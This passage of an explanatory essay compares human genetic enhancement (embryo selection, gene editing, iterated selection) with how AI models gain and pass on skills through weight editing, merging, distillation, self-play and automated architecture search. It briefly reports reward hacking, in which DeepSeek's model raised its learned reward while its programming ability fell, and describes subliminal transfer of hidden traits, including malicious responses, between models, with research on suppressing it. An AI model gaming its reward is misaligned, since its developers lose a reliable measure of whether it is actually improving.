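Here n is the number of embryos, and i(n) is how far the best of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations. R² is the share of the population's variation in IQ that the score predicts, and 15 converts standard deviations into IQ points. The formula halves R² because parents can choose only among their own embryos, and only about half of the genetic variation in a population lies between siblings.

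| Embryos | i(n) | Gain if R² = 0.05 | Gain if R² = 0.20 | Gain if R² = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.8 points | 5.5 points | 8.7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.7 points | 7.3 points | 11.5 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 6.0 points | 11.9 points | 18.8 points |

Improving the genetic scores used to choose embryos helps more than adding embryos. Choosing from ten times as many embryos increases the gain in intelligence by only about 63%, and a typical round of IVF produces about five embryos that can be tested.

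Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, tested this theory by simulating embryos from real people's genomes. Their genetic score predicted 4.3% of the variation in IQ. The expected gain was about 3 points from choosing among ten embryos and 2.5 from choosing among five, slightly more than Ritchie and Tucker-Drob's estimate for an extra year of compulsory schooling.

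The average gain is a poor guide to how any one child will turn out. In a more favourable example, Karavani and colleagues assumed that the score predicted 15% of the variation and that average parents chose from ten embryos. The child's expected IQ was 106, with about a one-in-four chance of an IQ below 100. The researchers also studied 28 large families with grown children. The child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of these families, according to Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*.

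### Why scores work less well between siblings

Halving R² accounts for siblings being more alike than strangers, but polygenic scores are also less accurate within a family. Suppose a variant does nothing to the brain but is more common in families that own a lot of books. It will seem to raise test scores, and including it in a polygenic score will help predict which of two strangers does better, but it won't help parents choose between two embryos, because both would grow up in the same house.

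Marriage patterns add to the problem because people tend to marry others with a similar education. Genetic variants that raise test scores therefore tend to occur together in the same families, so the estimated effect of each variant includes part of the effects of the others.

*Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence* (Lin et al., 2025) compares how well polygenic scores predict intelligence among unrelated people and within pairs of non-identical twins, using data from England and Wales. Among unrelated young adults, the correlation between polygenic score and intelligence was 0.30, but within twin pairs the effect was only 0.15. With ten embryos, the formula gives an expected gain of about 16.3 × R points, so using the within-pair figure reduces the gain from 4.9 points to 2.4.

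Lin and colleagues object to calling the difference a bias, because the whole correlation helps predict which children in a population are likely to have trouble learning to read. That is a fair point about schools, but it doesn't help parents choosing an embryo.

### What the companies claim

Several American companies now sell polygenic screening, and Herasight and Nucleus Genomics predict intelligence among other traits. NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026) reports prices of up to $50,000, plus the cost of IVF. The companies say that they have scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents, and that dozens, possibly hundreds, of babies have been born as a result.

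Herasight's researchers tested the company's intelligence score on 4,642 pairs of British siblings and found an effect of about 0.36 within families. The siblings' test had only 13 questions, so the researchers corrected for its unreliability. This is reasonable because an embryo's genes affect its later ability, not its luck on a short test. Combining the corrected result with one from American children gave an effect of 0.45. By the formula, parents could expect to gain about 7.3 points by choosing from ten embryos and 5.5 from five, more than twice what Karavani and colleagues estimated.

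*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, by the geneticist Sasha Gusev, argues that even an ideal score of this kind would gain only about six IQ points from ten embryos. Gusev bases this limit on a large study of siblings, in which common variants accounted for about 14% of the variation in intelligence. Before correction for unreliable tests, Herasight's effect corresponds to about 13%, just inside Gusev's limit. If the same correction were applied to Gusev's figure, the limit would rise to nearly eight points. Gusev and Herasight are therefore close on the likely size of the gain and disagree mainly about whether it matters. Gusev notes that when one person takes an IQ test twice, a month apart, the two scores differ by eight points on average.

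Critics have other objections that apply whatever the average gain. Outsiders can't fully check Herasight's score because the company keeps secret the details of how it was built, and Live Science (2026) points out that little compels such companies to be open about the science behind their services. The score's effect was also about a third smaller in African American children than in children of European descent.

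In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM) concluded that clinics should not offer polygenic screening outside supervised research, even for disease. Its ethics committee also opposes using the screening to select for nonmedical traits. Herasight and its competitors reply that they have validated their predictions carefully. But all the estimates come from people whose parents did not choose them as embryos for their intelligence scores, and nobody has yet measured the adult intelligence of anyone selected this way.

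### Editing genes

Selection can only use variants the parents already carry, while editing could add others. In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, twin girls in whom he had tried to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

Gene editing suits diseases that come from one faulty gene, because a single correction may be enough. Intelligence depends on thousands of variants, and each common one typically changes IQ by a fraction of a point. If each edit added 0.3 points, a gain of 15 points would take 50 successful edits. Researchers would also have to know which variants to change, because a variant that predicts high scores may have no effect itself and only lie near one that does. In SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*,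 Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight says that making many edits at once "may be quite a few years away".

At least one company, Bootstrap Bio in California, sought money to edit embryos, either to remove inherited diseases or to enhance desirable traits, according to Bloomberg's *'Superbabies' Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (2025). Its co-founder Chase Denecke said on a podcast quoted by NPR (2025) that preventing sickness was not enough. Bootstrap Bio stopped operating in late 2025. Manhattan Genomics, which wanted to prevent disease, has also closed. A report carried by the Center for Genetics and Society attributes the closures to money problems and internal conflict.

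*The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies* (Piquard, 2026) reports that two other American companies, Preventive and Origin Genomics, are still pursuing edited babies. Both present their work as a way to prevent disease. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) describes Origin testing its method on cells in a New York laboratory. In June, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that scientists had edited human embryos while they were still single cells. Every later cell can inherit a change made at that stage, whereas a later edit may reach only some of them.

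### The case for much larger genetic gains

Ordinary embryo selection allows one choice per generation. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, expected this to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years. They thought very large changes would become possible if laboratories could make eggs and sperm from stem cells, because they could then run many generations of selection without waiting for anyone to grow up. The procedure would go as follows:

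1. Read the DNA of a batch of embryos and keep those with the highest scores.
2. Take stem cells from these embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm.
3. Combine the eggs and sperm to make a new batch of embryos.
4. Repeat, then implant an embryo from the last batch.

According to *Iterated embryo selection*, an online encyclopedia entry, the main technical obstacle is making the eggs and sperm. Researchers have bred mice from eggs made out of stem cells, but nobody has completed even one round of the procedure with human cells.

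If a round took six months, ten rounds would take five years. Choosing the best of ten embryos in each round would add at most 115 IQ points if the score used to choose them predicted half the variation in IQ, and at most 37 if it predicted 5%. The real gains would be smaller, because each round reduces the variation left for the next.

The physicist Stephen Hsu argues that there is enough genetic variation to raise human intelligence far above its current range. Suppose that N variants affect intelligence equally and each person has an even chance of carrying the better version of each. The average person then has N/2 of the better versions, and the standard deviation is √N/2. Someone with all N would be N/2 above average, which is √N standard deviations. If N is 10,000, that is 100 standard deviations of genetic variation, or over 1,000 IQ points if genes account for half the variation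 in scores, though an IQ of 1,100 has no clear meaning. In this model, the chance of inheriting even 60% of the better versions is negligible, which explains why nobody has come near the limit.

Tsvi Benson-Tilles of the Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes such research, has looked for faster ways to exploit this variation. One is to select chromosomes instead of whole embryos, since even the best embryo out of ten has some mediocre chromosomes. If a laboratory could combine the best of ten versions of each of the 23 chromosome pairs in one cell, the gain would be up to √23 times as large, or nearly five times. A gain of 3.7 points from choosing among whole embryos would then become a gain of up to 18. Nobody has assembled a human embryo this way.

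Selective breeding has taken other traits far beyond their original range. At eight weeks old, meat chickens of a 2005 breed weighed more than four times as much as those of a 1957 breed given the same feed. This is good evidence that a trait can keep responding to selection for a long time. But heavy modern chickens are prone to lameness and heart failure, and breeders had the advantage of seeing each generation grow up before choosing the parents of the next.

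### Trade-offs and physical limits

If a simple change could make people cleverer without drawbacks, we might expect evolution to have made it already. Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig argued in "Why Aren't We Smarter Already?" (2011) that enhancements therefore tend to come with trade-offs. A person who forgot nothing might struggle to pick out what mattered, and a stimulant that helps someone who concentrates poorly may distract someone who already concentrates well. The reversal that Bowman and colleagues found in their knapsack experiment fits this argument.

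However, evolution favoured traits that helped people have surviving children in the conditions of the time, and some of those conditions have changed. The brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses about 20% of the body's resting energy. That was a serious disadvantage when food was scarce, but a person who needed an extra 100 calories a day could now get them from a banana. Caesarean births have also made the birth canal less of a limit on the size of a baby's head. But a bigger head may not help much, because the correlation between brain size and IQ is only about 0.2 to 0.3.

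It is still unclear whether high intelligence scores bring other risks. Carmi Lab warns that variants linked to higher IQ are also linked to autism and anorexia. Herasight's researchers compared their score with 20 psychological traits in American children and found mostly favourable associations, such as fewer symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and no sign of more autistic traits. These results are reassuring about differences of the size found among ordinary children, but they are much weaker evidence about someone 50 or 100 points above the average.

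### Why experiments on people are slow

Nobody can experiment on children as freely as developers experiment on copies of a model. An embryo can't consent, and an edited person may pass an editing error on to descendants. Many countries ban pregnancies with edited embryos, and the US Congress has prevented the Food and Drug Administration from considering such trials since 2015.

A trial of embryo selection would be easier to justify, because doctors would be choosing among embryos that the parents had already made. Half the couples could receive their highest-scoring embryo and the other half a random healthy one. Researchers would need about 400 children in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point gain. Testing the children at age ten would give a fair indication, but the final result would take about 20 years. Lin and colleagues found that polygenic scores predict intelligence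 better in adults than in children, so an early test might underestimate the effect.

Genetically enhanced people could in principle be better at enhancing the next generation. One participant in the *SRG 4* discussion rewrote Good's argument with "person" in place of "machine". If such repeated enhancement worked, human reproduction would become an "extendible method" in Chalmers's sense. But each generation would need two decades or more to grow up and learn enough genetics to improve the next.

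Iterated selection would shorten the time between rounds of breeding, but not the time children take to grow up. It would also rely on a polygenic score that researchers had fitted to people with ordinary combinations of variants. A laboratory could finish ten rounds in five years, but would then have to wait another 20 to find out whether the score still predicted intelligence so far outside that range.

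## What one model can pass directly to another

Engineers can read and overwrite a model's weights without understanding them. A single weight usually contributes to many unrelated abilities, and each ability depends on weights across much of the network. In that sense a model's weights are about as hard to understand as a brain, which is a problem for Sotala's idea of moving a skill between minds as a self-contained module.

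Unlike neuroscientists, researchers who study the insides of models can record everything that happens in a network, change one part and run the same input again. In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this while a model named the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal activity that represented Texas, and when they replaced it with the activity for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. But their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also changed only the network's activity during a single answer, not its weights.

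### Editing facts in the weights

Researchers can change the weights themselves to replace a single fact. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Their method treats one layer of the network as a lookup table, W. The layer receives a list of numbers, k, that represents the Eiffel Tower, and its output, Wk, leads the model to Paris. To replace that output with a new one, v, the simplest edit is

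W(new) = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk).

Multiplying the new table by k gives exactly v. For any other input q, the output shifts by (v − Wk)(kᵀq) / (kᵀk), which is zero only if q and k don't overlap (kᵀq = 0). Inputs in real models overlap, so an edit about the Eiffel Tower slightly changes other answers. Meng and colleagues' full formula reduces these changes, but they can still build up over many edits.

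How fast the damage builds up depends on the method. *ManiEdit* (2026) tested ways of adding longer passages of text to a model with 7 billion weights. With two existing methods, the model's scores on three language tests fell almost to zero after 100 edits, and with a third they did by 500. The paper's own method kept the scores near their original level through 500 edits. *FisherEdit* (2026) edited short facts and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among. Perplexity rose only from 10.8 after 200 edits to 11.1 after 1,000. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) found that two well-known methods badly damaged arithmetic and language skills when they inserted thousands of facts at once. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found no observable loss of general ability in another type of language model.

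Most of these papers propose the method that did best in their own tests, so independent tests might show weaker results. A more basic limit is that the edits changed facts and passages but didn't make any model better at algebra.

### Copying and merging

Copying a whole model transfers its skills, even if nobody understands how they work. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, has 671 billion weights. At one byte per weight, a ten-gigabit-per-second connection could send it to another data centre in about nine minutes. The copy would have all the original's abilities and faults. But copying replaces the model at the other end rather than adding to it, so if the old model was better at law, that advantage is lost.

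Merging can combine the skills of two models if they are closely related. Suppose developers start from a model with weights θ₀ and train two copies on different tasks, which gives them θ₁ and θ₂. In the simplest version, they add both sets of changes to the original:

θ(merged) = θ₀ + a(θ₁ − θ₀) + b(θ₂ − θ₀).

The numbers a and b set how much of each change to keep, and developers can try many values for much less than the cost of another training run. In 2024 Takuya Akiba and colleagues at Sakana AI merged a Japanese-language model with two maths models descended from the same model. The merged model solved 52% of a set of maths problems in Japanese, compared with 30% for the best of the three models used to make it.

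Merging unrelated models usually fails, even if they have the same architecture. Two networks can do the same calculation with their units in a different order, so that unit 5 in one has the same function as unit 900 in the other. Averaging the networks then combines units with different functions. Merging avoids this problem only when the models were trained from the same earlier model. Bostrom raised the same difficulty about downloading knowledge from one brain to another.

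### Distillation

Distillation gets around this by passing on behaviour instead of weights. One model, the teacher, produces outputs, and another, the student, trains to reproduce them. The two can differ in size and architecture. In the version that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described in 2015, the student learns from the probability that the teacher gives to every possible answer. A common form of the loss is

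L = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)],

where p(y) is the teacher's probability for answer y and q(y) is the student's. The loss is zero when they agree on everything. If the teacher gives a photograph a 90% chance of showing a cat, 9% a lynx and 1% a car, the student learns that cats look more like lynxes than like cars. A plain label, "cat", would not have included that.

With language models, developers often use only the text that the teacher writes. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company did this:

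1. DeepSeek collected questions, mostly in mathematics and programming.
2. An intermediate version of R1 wrote several answers to each question, including the working.
3. Checking programs, or a model that had the correct answer to compare, rejected the wrong answers. Filters removed text that was hard to read.
4. DeepSeek combined the remaining 600,000 or so worked answers with about 200,000 examples of writing and other tasks.
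5. Six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families trained on the whole set two or three times.

The loss in the last step is

L = −Σ log q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where x is the question and yₜ is the next piece of the teacher's answer. It falls as the student gives a higher probability to each piece that the teacher wrote.

The table shows the results for the student with 32 billion weights. AIME is a mathematics contest for strong high-school students, MATH-500 has easier competition problems, and GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions. The starting scores, which Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues reported in 2025, are for the standard chat version of the same Qwen model, so they are only a rough baseline.

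| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chat version | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| After reinforcement learning without a teacher | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
| After distillation from DeepSeek-R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |

With reinforcement learning, the same base model tried problems for over 10,000 training steps and received a reward for correct answers. It still learned less from this practice than from a better model's worked answers.

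Some skills transferred better than others. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion weights, solved 28.9% of the AIME problems, about three times as many as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which doesn't write out long reasoning before it answers. On the science questions, the student scored 33.8%, below GPT-4o's 49.9%.

Some of the gain may also have come from abilities the students already had. Muennighoff and colleagues used only 1,000 worked answers to raise the 32-billion-weight model's AIME score from 26.7% to 50%. A model can't learn much mathematics from a thousand answers, so the training probably helped it make better use of abilities it already had. Small models seem to need more examples. In *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025), a 1.5-billion-weight model trained on the same thousand examples scored 6.7% on AIME, while DeepSeek's student of that size scored 40%. DeepSeek's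 student had an advantage, though, because it began as a specialised mathematics model.

In 2026 many researchers began using distillation without a second model. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the teacher is the model when it is shown the solution, and the student is the same model without it. The student writes an answer and then trains to match the probabilities the teacher gives to each word. The basic method consistently failed on models that already reasoned at length. One cause is that the teacher, having seen the solution, writes shorter, more direct text, and the student learns that style instead of the reasoning.

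### Judgments, checks and self-play

A model can also help train another by judging its answers. DeepSeek had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare pairs of answers to everyday questions. It made each comparison four times with the order shuffled, because AI judges can favour whichever answer they see in a particular position. DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner and used them to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score r. Reward models usually learn these scores from the formula

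probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

The score is then the model's reward in training. This works for tasks such as giving advice, where no program can check the answer, but it can lead to reward hacking. When DeepSeek trained on these scores for too long, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests. The company therefore used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage of training. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that when a model judges itself, training reinforces the mistakes it is most confident about.

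A reliable outside check lets a model improve with no better teacher at all. The classic example is AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017. Like AlphaGo Zero, it learned only by playing against itself, but it could learn chess and shogi as well as Go. Before each move, it used its neural network to search through possible continuations. This produced better move probabilities, π, than the network's first guess, p. When the game ended with result z, training changed the network to reduce

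(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

where v is the network's forecast of the result. (The full formula also penalises large weights.) The network was in effect distilling its own search, and the better network then made the next search better. In chess, AlphaZero overtook the leading program Stockfish after about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips.

Some language models now practise in a similar way, with one copy setting problems for another to solve. Chen and colleagues report that this works remarkably well when a program can check the answers. But it tends to collapse if bad data get in or the rewards stop reflecting reality, and the problem-setter often settles on a narrow range of problems. DeepSeek tried an AlphaZero-style search and couldn't get it to keep improving the model. A text has far more possible continuations than a chess position, and the company found it hard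 to train a network to predict which partial answers would succeed.

Reinforcement learning with a program that checks answers can also take a student beyond what it learned by imitation. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists results in which further reinforcement learning raised the 32-billion-weight student from 72.6% to 79.7% on AIME, almost level with its teacher, and the smallest student from 28.9% to 43.1%. The checking program supplies information that imitation alone doesn't, namely which of the teacher's habits are mistakes.

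### Models that write their own lessons

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a model to produce its own training data. In their method, SEAL, the model reads a passage and lists statements that follow from it. A small update to the weights trains the model on that list, and the model then answers questions without seeing the passage. If the answers improve, further training makes the model more likely to write similar lists.

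| What the model trained on | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and its own lists, before practice | 39.7% |
| The passage and lists by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| The passage and its own lists, after practice | 47.0% |

After two rounds of practice with SEAL, a model with 7 billion weights could write lessons for itself roughly as well as a much stronger model could. Further rounds added little. As the model learned passages one after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones. SEAL also needed questions with known answers for every passage, so it still relied on an outside check.

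Other systems leave the weights unchanged and store new skills as documents of instructions and code that any agent can load. These documents are the closest thing in use to Sotala's self-contained module. Chen and colleagues report that on one benchmark, documents written by people raised agents' success rates by 16.2 points, while documents written by models brought no measurable gain. Several 2026 systems try to close that gap by training models to write, test and revise these documents.

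### How training on machine output goes wrong

If models train only on the output of earlier models, rare knowledge tends to disappear. Suppose one sentence in a thousand mentions a certain bird. A sample of 1,000 sentences will miss the bird with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A model that trains on such a sample may never mention the bird, and then models trained only on its output can't learn about it either.

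Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues demonstrated this "model collapse" with a small language model in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained each generation on text generated by the previous one. When they kept none of the original text, perplexity on real text rose from about 20 to 28. When they kept a random 10% of it in each generation's training data, the model got only slightly worse.

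The main reply is that developers don't throw away their old data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that, in a simple statistical model, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each generation's data replace the last. If the data accumulate, the error never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times what it was with real data alone. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, which explains part of the dispute. An error that rises by 64% and then levels off is a collapse under a definition that counts any rise, but not under one that requires the error to grow without limit.

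*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated data can still do worse than one trained only on real data. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites research in which mixing in real data didn't prevent collapse. The theory in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) suggests that a model can avoid collapse even on purely synthetic data if the sources behind those data are stable. Nobody has established how little outside information is enough to prevent collapse. DeepSeek's student models are not a counterexample to Shumailov and colleagues' findings, because they learned from filtered answers and for only one generation.

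Imitation can also pass on traits that nobody meant to transfer. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026). They told a teacher model to love a particular animal or person and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then trained a student with the same starting weights on those numbers alone. In one case, the student named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on an ordinary model's numbers. The effect was weaker for animals, was sometimes reversed, and was almost absent in one of the three models.

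A likely reason is that the teacher and student have the same starting weights, so changes that make the student produce numbers like the teacher's also give it the teacher's other traits. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) says the effect doesn't appear when the two come from different starting models, although *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites a later finding that ordinary text can carry a trait between architectures.

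In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) think the danger is smaller than it looks. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, a method that saves compute by training only a small add-on to the weights. The effect also depended on the instructions the student was given. One student named the wolf as its favourite animal in about 50% of answers when it had the same standard instructions as in training, but in only 13% without them. The replication by van der Weijden and colleagues also used LoRA, so it doesn't contradict the finding that the effect disappears without it.

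### Comparison with teaching a person

| Measure | Copying a model | Distilling a model | Teaching a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain on held-out tasks | Everything the original can do | Much of the teacher's advantage in the chosen subjects | The skill taught, and perhaps a few IQ points per year of school |
| Time for one round | Minutes | Hours or days | Months or years |
| Cost | Storage and chips | About $3,000 in the 32-billion-weight example | About 1,000 hours of lessons a year |
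| Copying the result | The same file works everywhere | The same file works everywhere | Each pupil has to learn it again |
| Adding to earlier gains | No, because the copy replaces the old model | Often, but new training can erase old skills | Often, but people forget and time runs out |

The $3,000 estimate assumes six arithmetic operations per weight for each piece of text, chips running at 40% of their top speed, and the $2 an hour that DeepSeek uses in its own accounts. It leaves out the cost of making the examples and of the student's original training. By comparison, DeepSeek put the cost of teaching R1 itself to reason at $294,000, on top of the cost of its base model, so passing on a skill can cost much less than discovering it.

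However, people need far fewer examples than machines do. DeepSeek's examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens (words or parts of words), which would take a person roughly 70 years to read at eight hours a day. Machines make up for this by reading much faster, and only one model has to do the reading because it can then be copied.

### What editing by design would look like

Research on subliminal learning has produced something close to a deliberate edit. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, compared the weight changes from training on several datasets generated by the same teacher. The datasets covered different tasks but carried the same hidden trait, so the part that all the weight changes shared pointed to the trait. Subtracting that part suppressed a preference for a particular animal with almost no effect on the tasks, and the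 researchers didn't need to know the trait beforehand. Liu, Dong and Fan (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, intervened during training instead and cut the transfer of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45%.

Both methods suppress something that training would otherwise add. To show that they could add a skill such as algebra by design, researchers would have to specify in advance which weights they would change, how much the model's algebra would improve, and which other abilities would stay the same. They would have to calculate the change without training the model on algebra examples, then test the edited model on new problems. They would also have to repeat the result in a model with a different ancestor, to show that they understood the skill and not just one network. If ordinary training could produce the same gain for less money, the edit would be an important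 scientific result but would not make machines easier to improve.

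## Whether automated search finds better architectures and learning rules than people do

Nobody knows which weights to change to give a model a new skill, but its architecture and learning rule usually fit in a few hundred lines of readable code. A program can rewrite those lines, train a model with the new version and measure the result. Researchers have automated this kind of search for about a decade.

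The results are hard to interpret. People decide what the search program is allowed to change and what score it should raise, so they deserve part of the credit for any success. Most searches also use small models, and an improvement to a small model may disappear in a large one.

### The parts of a search

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, divide an automated search into three parts:

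- The search space is the set of designs the program may consider.
- The search method decides which designs to try. The simplest method picks them at random.
- The evaluation method gives each design a score, either by training it fully or by some cheaper estimate.

Suppose a program designs a 15-layer network for recognising images. For each layer it chooses the height, width and number of the filters that scan the image, with four options for each. That makes 64 possible designs for each layer and 64¹⁵, or about 10²⁷, possible networks. Nobody can train more than a tiny fraction of them. The search is still narrow, because every one of these networks is a stack of 15 layers of filters.

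### Zoph and Le's controller

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used options much like these. They worked at Google, and their test was CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs that a network has to sort into ten classes, such as cats and trucks. One network, the controller, designed the others:

1. The controller wrote out a design as a list of choices, layer by layer, including which earlier layers to connect to each new one.
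2. A program built that network and trained it on 45,000 images.
3. The program measured the network's accuracy on 5,000 other images and turned it into a reward, R.
4. A learning rule changed the controller's weights to make successful designs more likely.

The change in the last step was proportional to the average of

(R − b) ∇ log P(design),

where P is the probability that the controller gave to the design and b is a running average of earlier rewards. A design that beat the average became more likely, and one that fell short became less likely.

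The search trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time on 800 graphics processors (GPUs). *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of 1,000 papers, says the search took two weeks, which comes to about 11,200 GPU-days.

The best design the search found misclassified 4.47% of the test images. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer, which cut the error to 3.65%. The best human design of a similar kind, DenseNet, had an error of 3.74%, and a newer version had 3.46%. The search roughly matched the best human designs, but Zoph and Le gave it a good deal of help by choosing the options it could choose from, deciding where two special layers would go, widening the winning network and tuning its training.

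Zoph and Le also searched for a better recurrent cell, the repeated unit in most language models of the time. The new cell beat the best published result on a standard language test. It also slightly improved Google's much larger translation system, so the gain carried over to a different task and a larger scale. But in 2017 other researchers at Google published the transformer, which soon replaced recurrent cells in most language models. Zoph and Le's search could not have found the transformer, because it covered only recurrent cells.

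### Cheaper searches

Most of the computation went into training every candidate architecture from scratch. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (2018) introduced ENAS, which avoids this by treating all candidates as parts of one large network. If two candidates use the same operation in the same place, they share its weights, so training one partly trains the other.

Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, found a way to avoid trying designs one at a time. At each position, their network computes every candidate operation and blends the results:

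output = Σ wᵢoᵢ(x), with wᵢ = e^(αᵢ) / Σ e^(αⱼ).

Here oᵢ(x) is the result of operation i, and αᵢ sets how much it counts. *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019) explains that training alternates between adjusting the network's ordinary weights to do better on the training data and adjusting the α values to do better on separate validation data. When training ends, the program keeps the operations with the highest α values and discards the rest. A DARTS search on the language test took about two GPU-days, thousands of times less than Zoph and Le's work.

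The scores became less reliable as they took less compute to produce. According to *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019), weight sharing keeps any one design from reaching its best performance, because the weights also have to suit all the others. *Super Apriel* (2026) notes that the ranking of designs under shared weights may still differ from their ranking when each is trained alone.

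### Random search does about as well

ENAS and DARTS seemed far better than random search, but on the language test, the ENAS paper compared its result with only one random design and the DARTS paper with only eight. Li and Talwalkar gave random search about as much computation as DARTS used, which was enough to try more than 300 designs, and stopped training the weak ones early. They also tried random search with shared weights.

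The table gives perplexity on the language test, where lower is better.

| Source of the design | Test perplexity |
|---|---|
| People | 54.4 |
| Random search with shared weights | 55.5 |
| DARTS | 55.7 |
| ENAS | 56.3 as published, 58.6 when retrained |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 |

When Li and Talwalkar repeated the random search with shared weights, starting from different random numbers, they got 56.5 instead of 55.5. That difference is larger than most of the gaps in the table. They also examined 12 papers from leading conferences that introduced new search methods, and none gave enough information to reproduce its results exactly.

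A likely explanation is that people had already built most of the gain into the search space. Experts had chosen operations they knew worked and a pattern for combining them, so most random designs were good. Consistent with this, Antoine Yang and colleagues found in 2020 that designs in the DARTS image search space differed little in accuracy, and that the tricks people used in training mattered more than the design.

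Search methods can still help. Zoph and Le's controller found clearly better recurrent cells than random search did. In 2019 Mingxing Tan and Quoc Le used automated search to find a small image network that balanced accuracy against computation, then worked out a rule for enlarging it themselves. The largest version, EfficientNet-B7, matched the best accuracy on a major image test with about an eighth as many weights as the previous leader.

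### Refining the transformer

In 2019 David So and colleagues at Google ran an evolutionary search for improvements to the transformer, starting from the version people had designed and scoring the candidates on translation. The result, the Evolved Transformer, matched the quality of a large transformer while using 38% fewer weights. But in 2021 Sharan Narang and colleagues tested dozens of published changes to the transformer, including this one, in a single codebase and found that most brought no meaningful improvement.

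So and colleagues' next search, Primer (2021), chose among simpler building blocks and scored each candidate design by its error in predicting text. Most of Primer's gain came from two small changes, one of which squares the output of a standard function inside each layer. At 1.9 billion weights, Primer needed about a third of the transformer's training computation to reach the same performance. NVIDIA later used the squared function in its Nemotron models, so at least one machine-found change has lasted, though it is a refinement of a human design.

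Companies now use automated search to make trained models cheaper to run. Ordinary "full" attention compares each word with every earlier word, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. Linear attention instead keeps a fixed-size summary of the earlier words, so the work only doubles, but the summary loses some details. Many new models combine the two.

Gu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Jet-Nemotron*, used search to decide how to combine full and linear attention. They gave every layer of a trained model both options, trained it while switching among the combinations at random, and then searched for the best places to keep a few full-attention layers. They also compared existing kinds of linear attention, improved the best one themselves, and searched for the best sizes for its parts. The table shows how many percentage points each step added to accuracy.

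| Step | Done by | Mathematics | Retrieving facts from a text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing the full-attention layers | Search | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Choosing a kind of linear attention | People | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| Improving it | People | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Choosing the sizes | Search | 2.1 | 0.5 |

Search therefore supplied 6.8 of the 8.4 points gained in mathematics and 4.5 of the 7.8 in retrieval. These shares depend partly on the order of the steps, because later steps had less left to improve. The new model also generated text up to 53.6 times as fast as a comparable model with full attention, but most of that speedup came from linear attention, which people invented. All the human-designed versions that Gu and colleagues compared ran at similar speeds.

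Gu and colleagues searched in a full-sized model, so they didn't have to assume that results from a tiny one would carry over. But they concede that their designs may not be the best for training a model from scratch.

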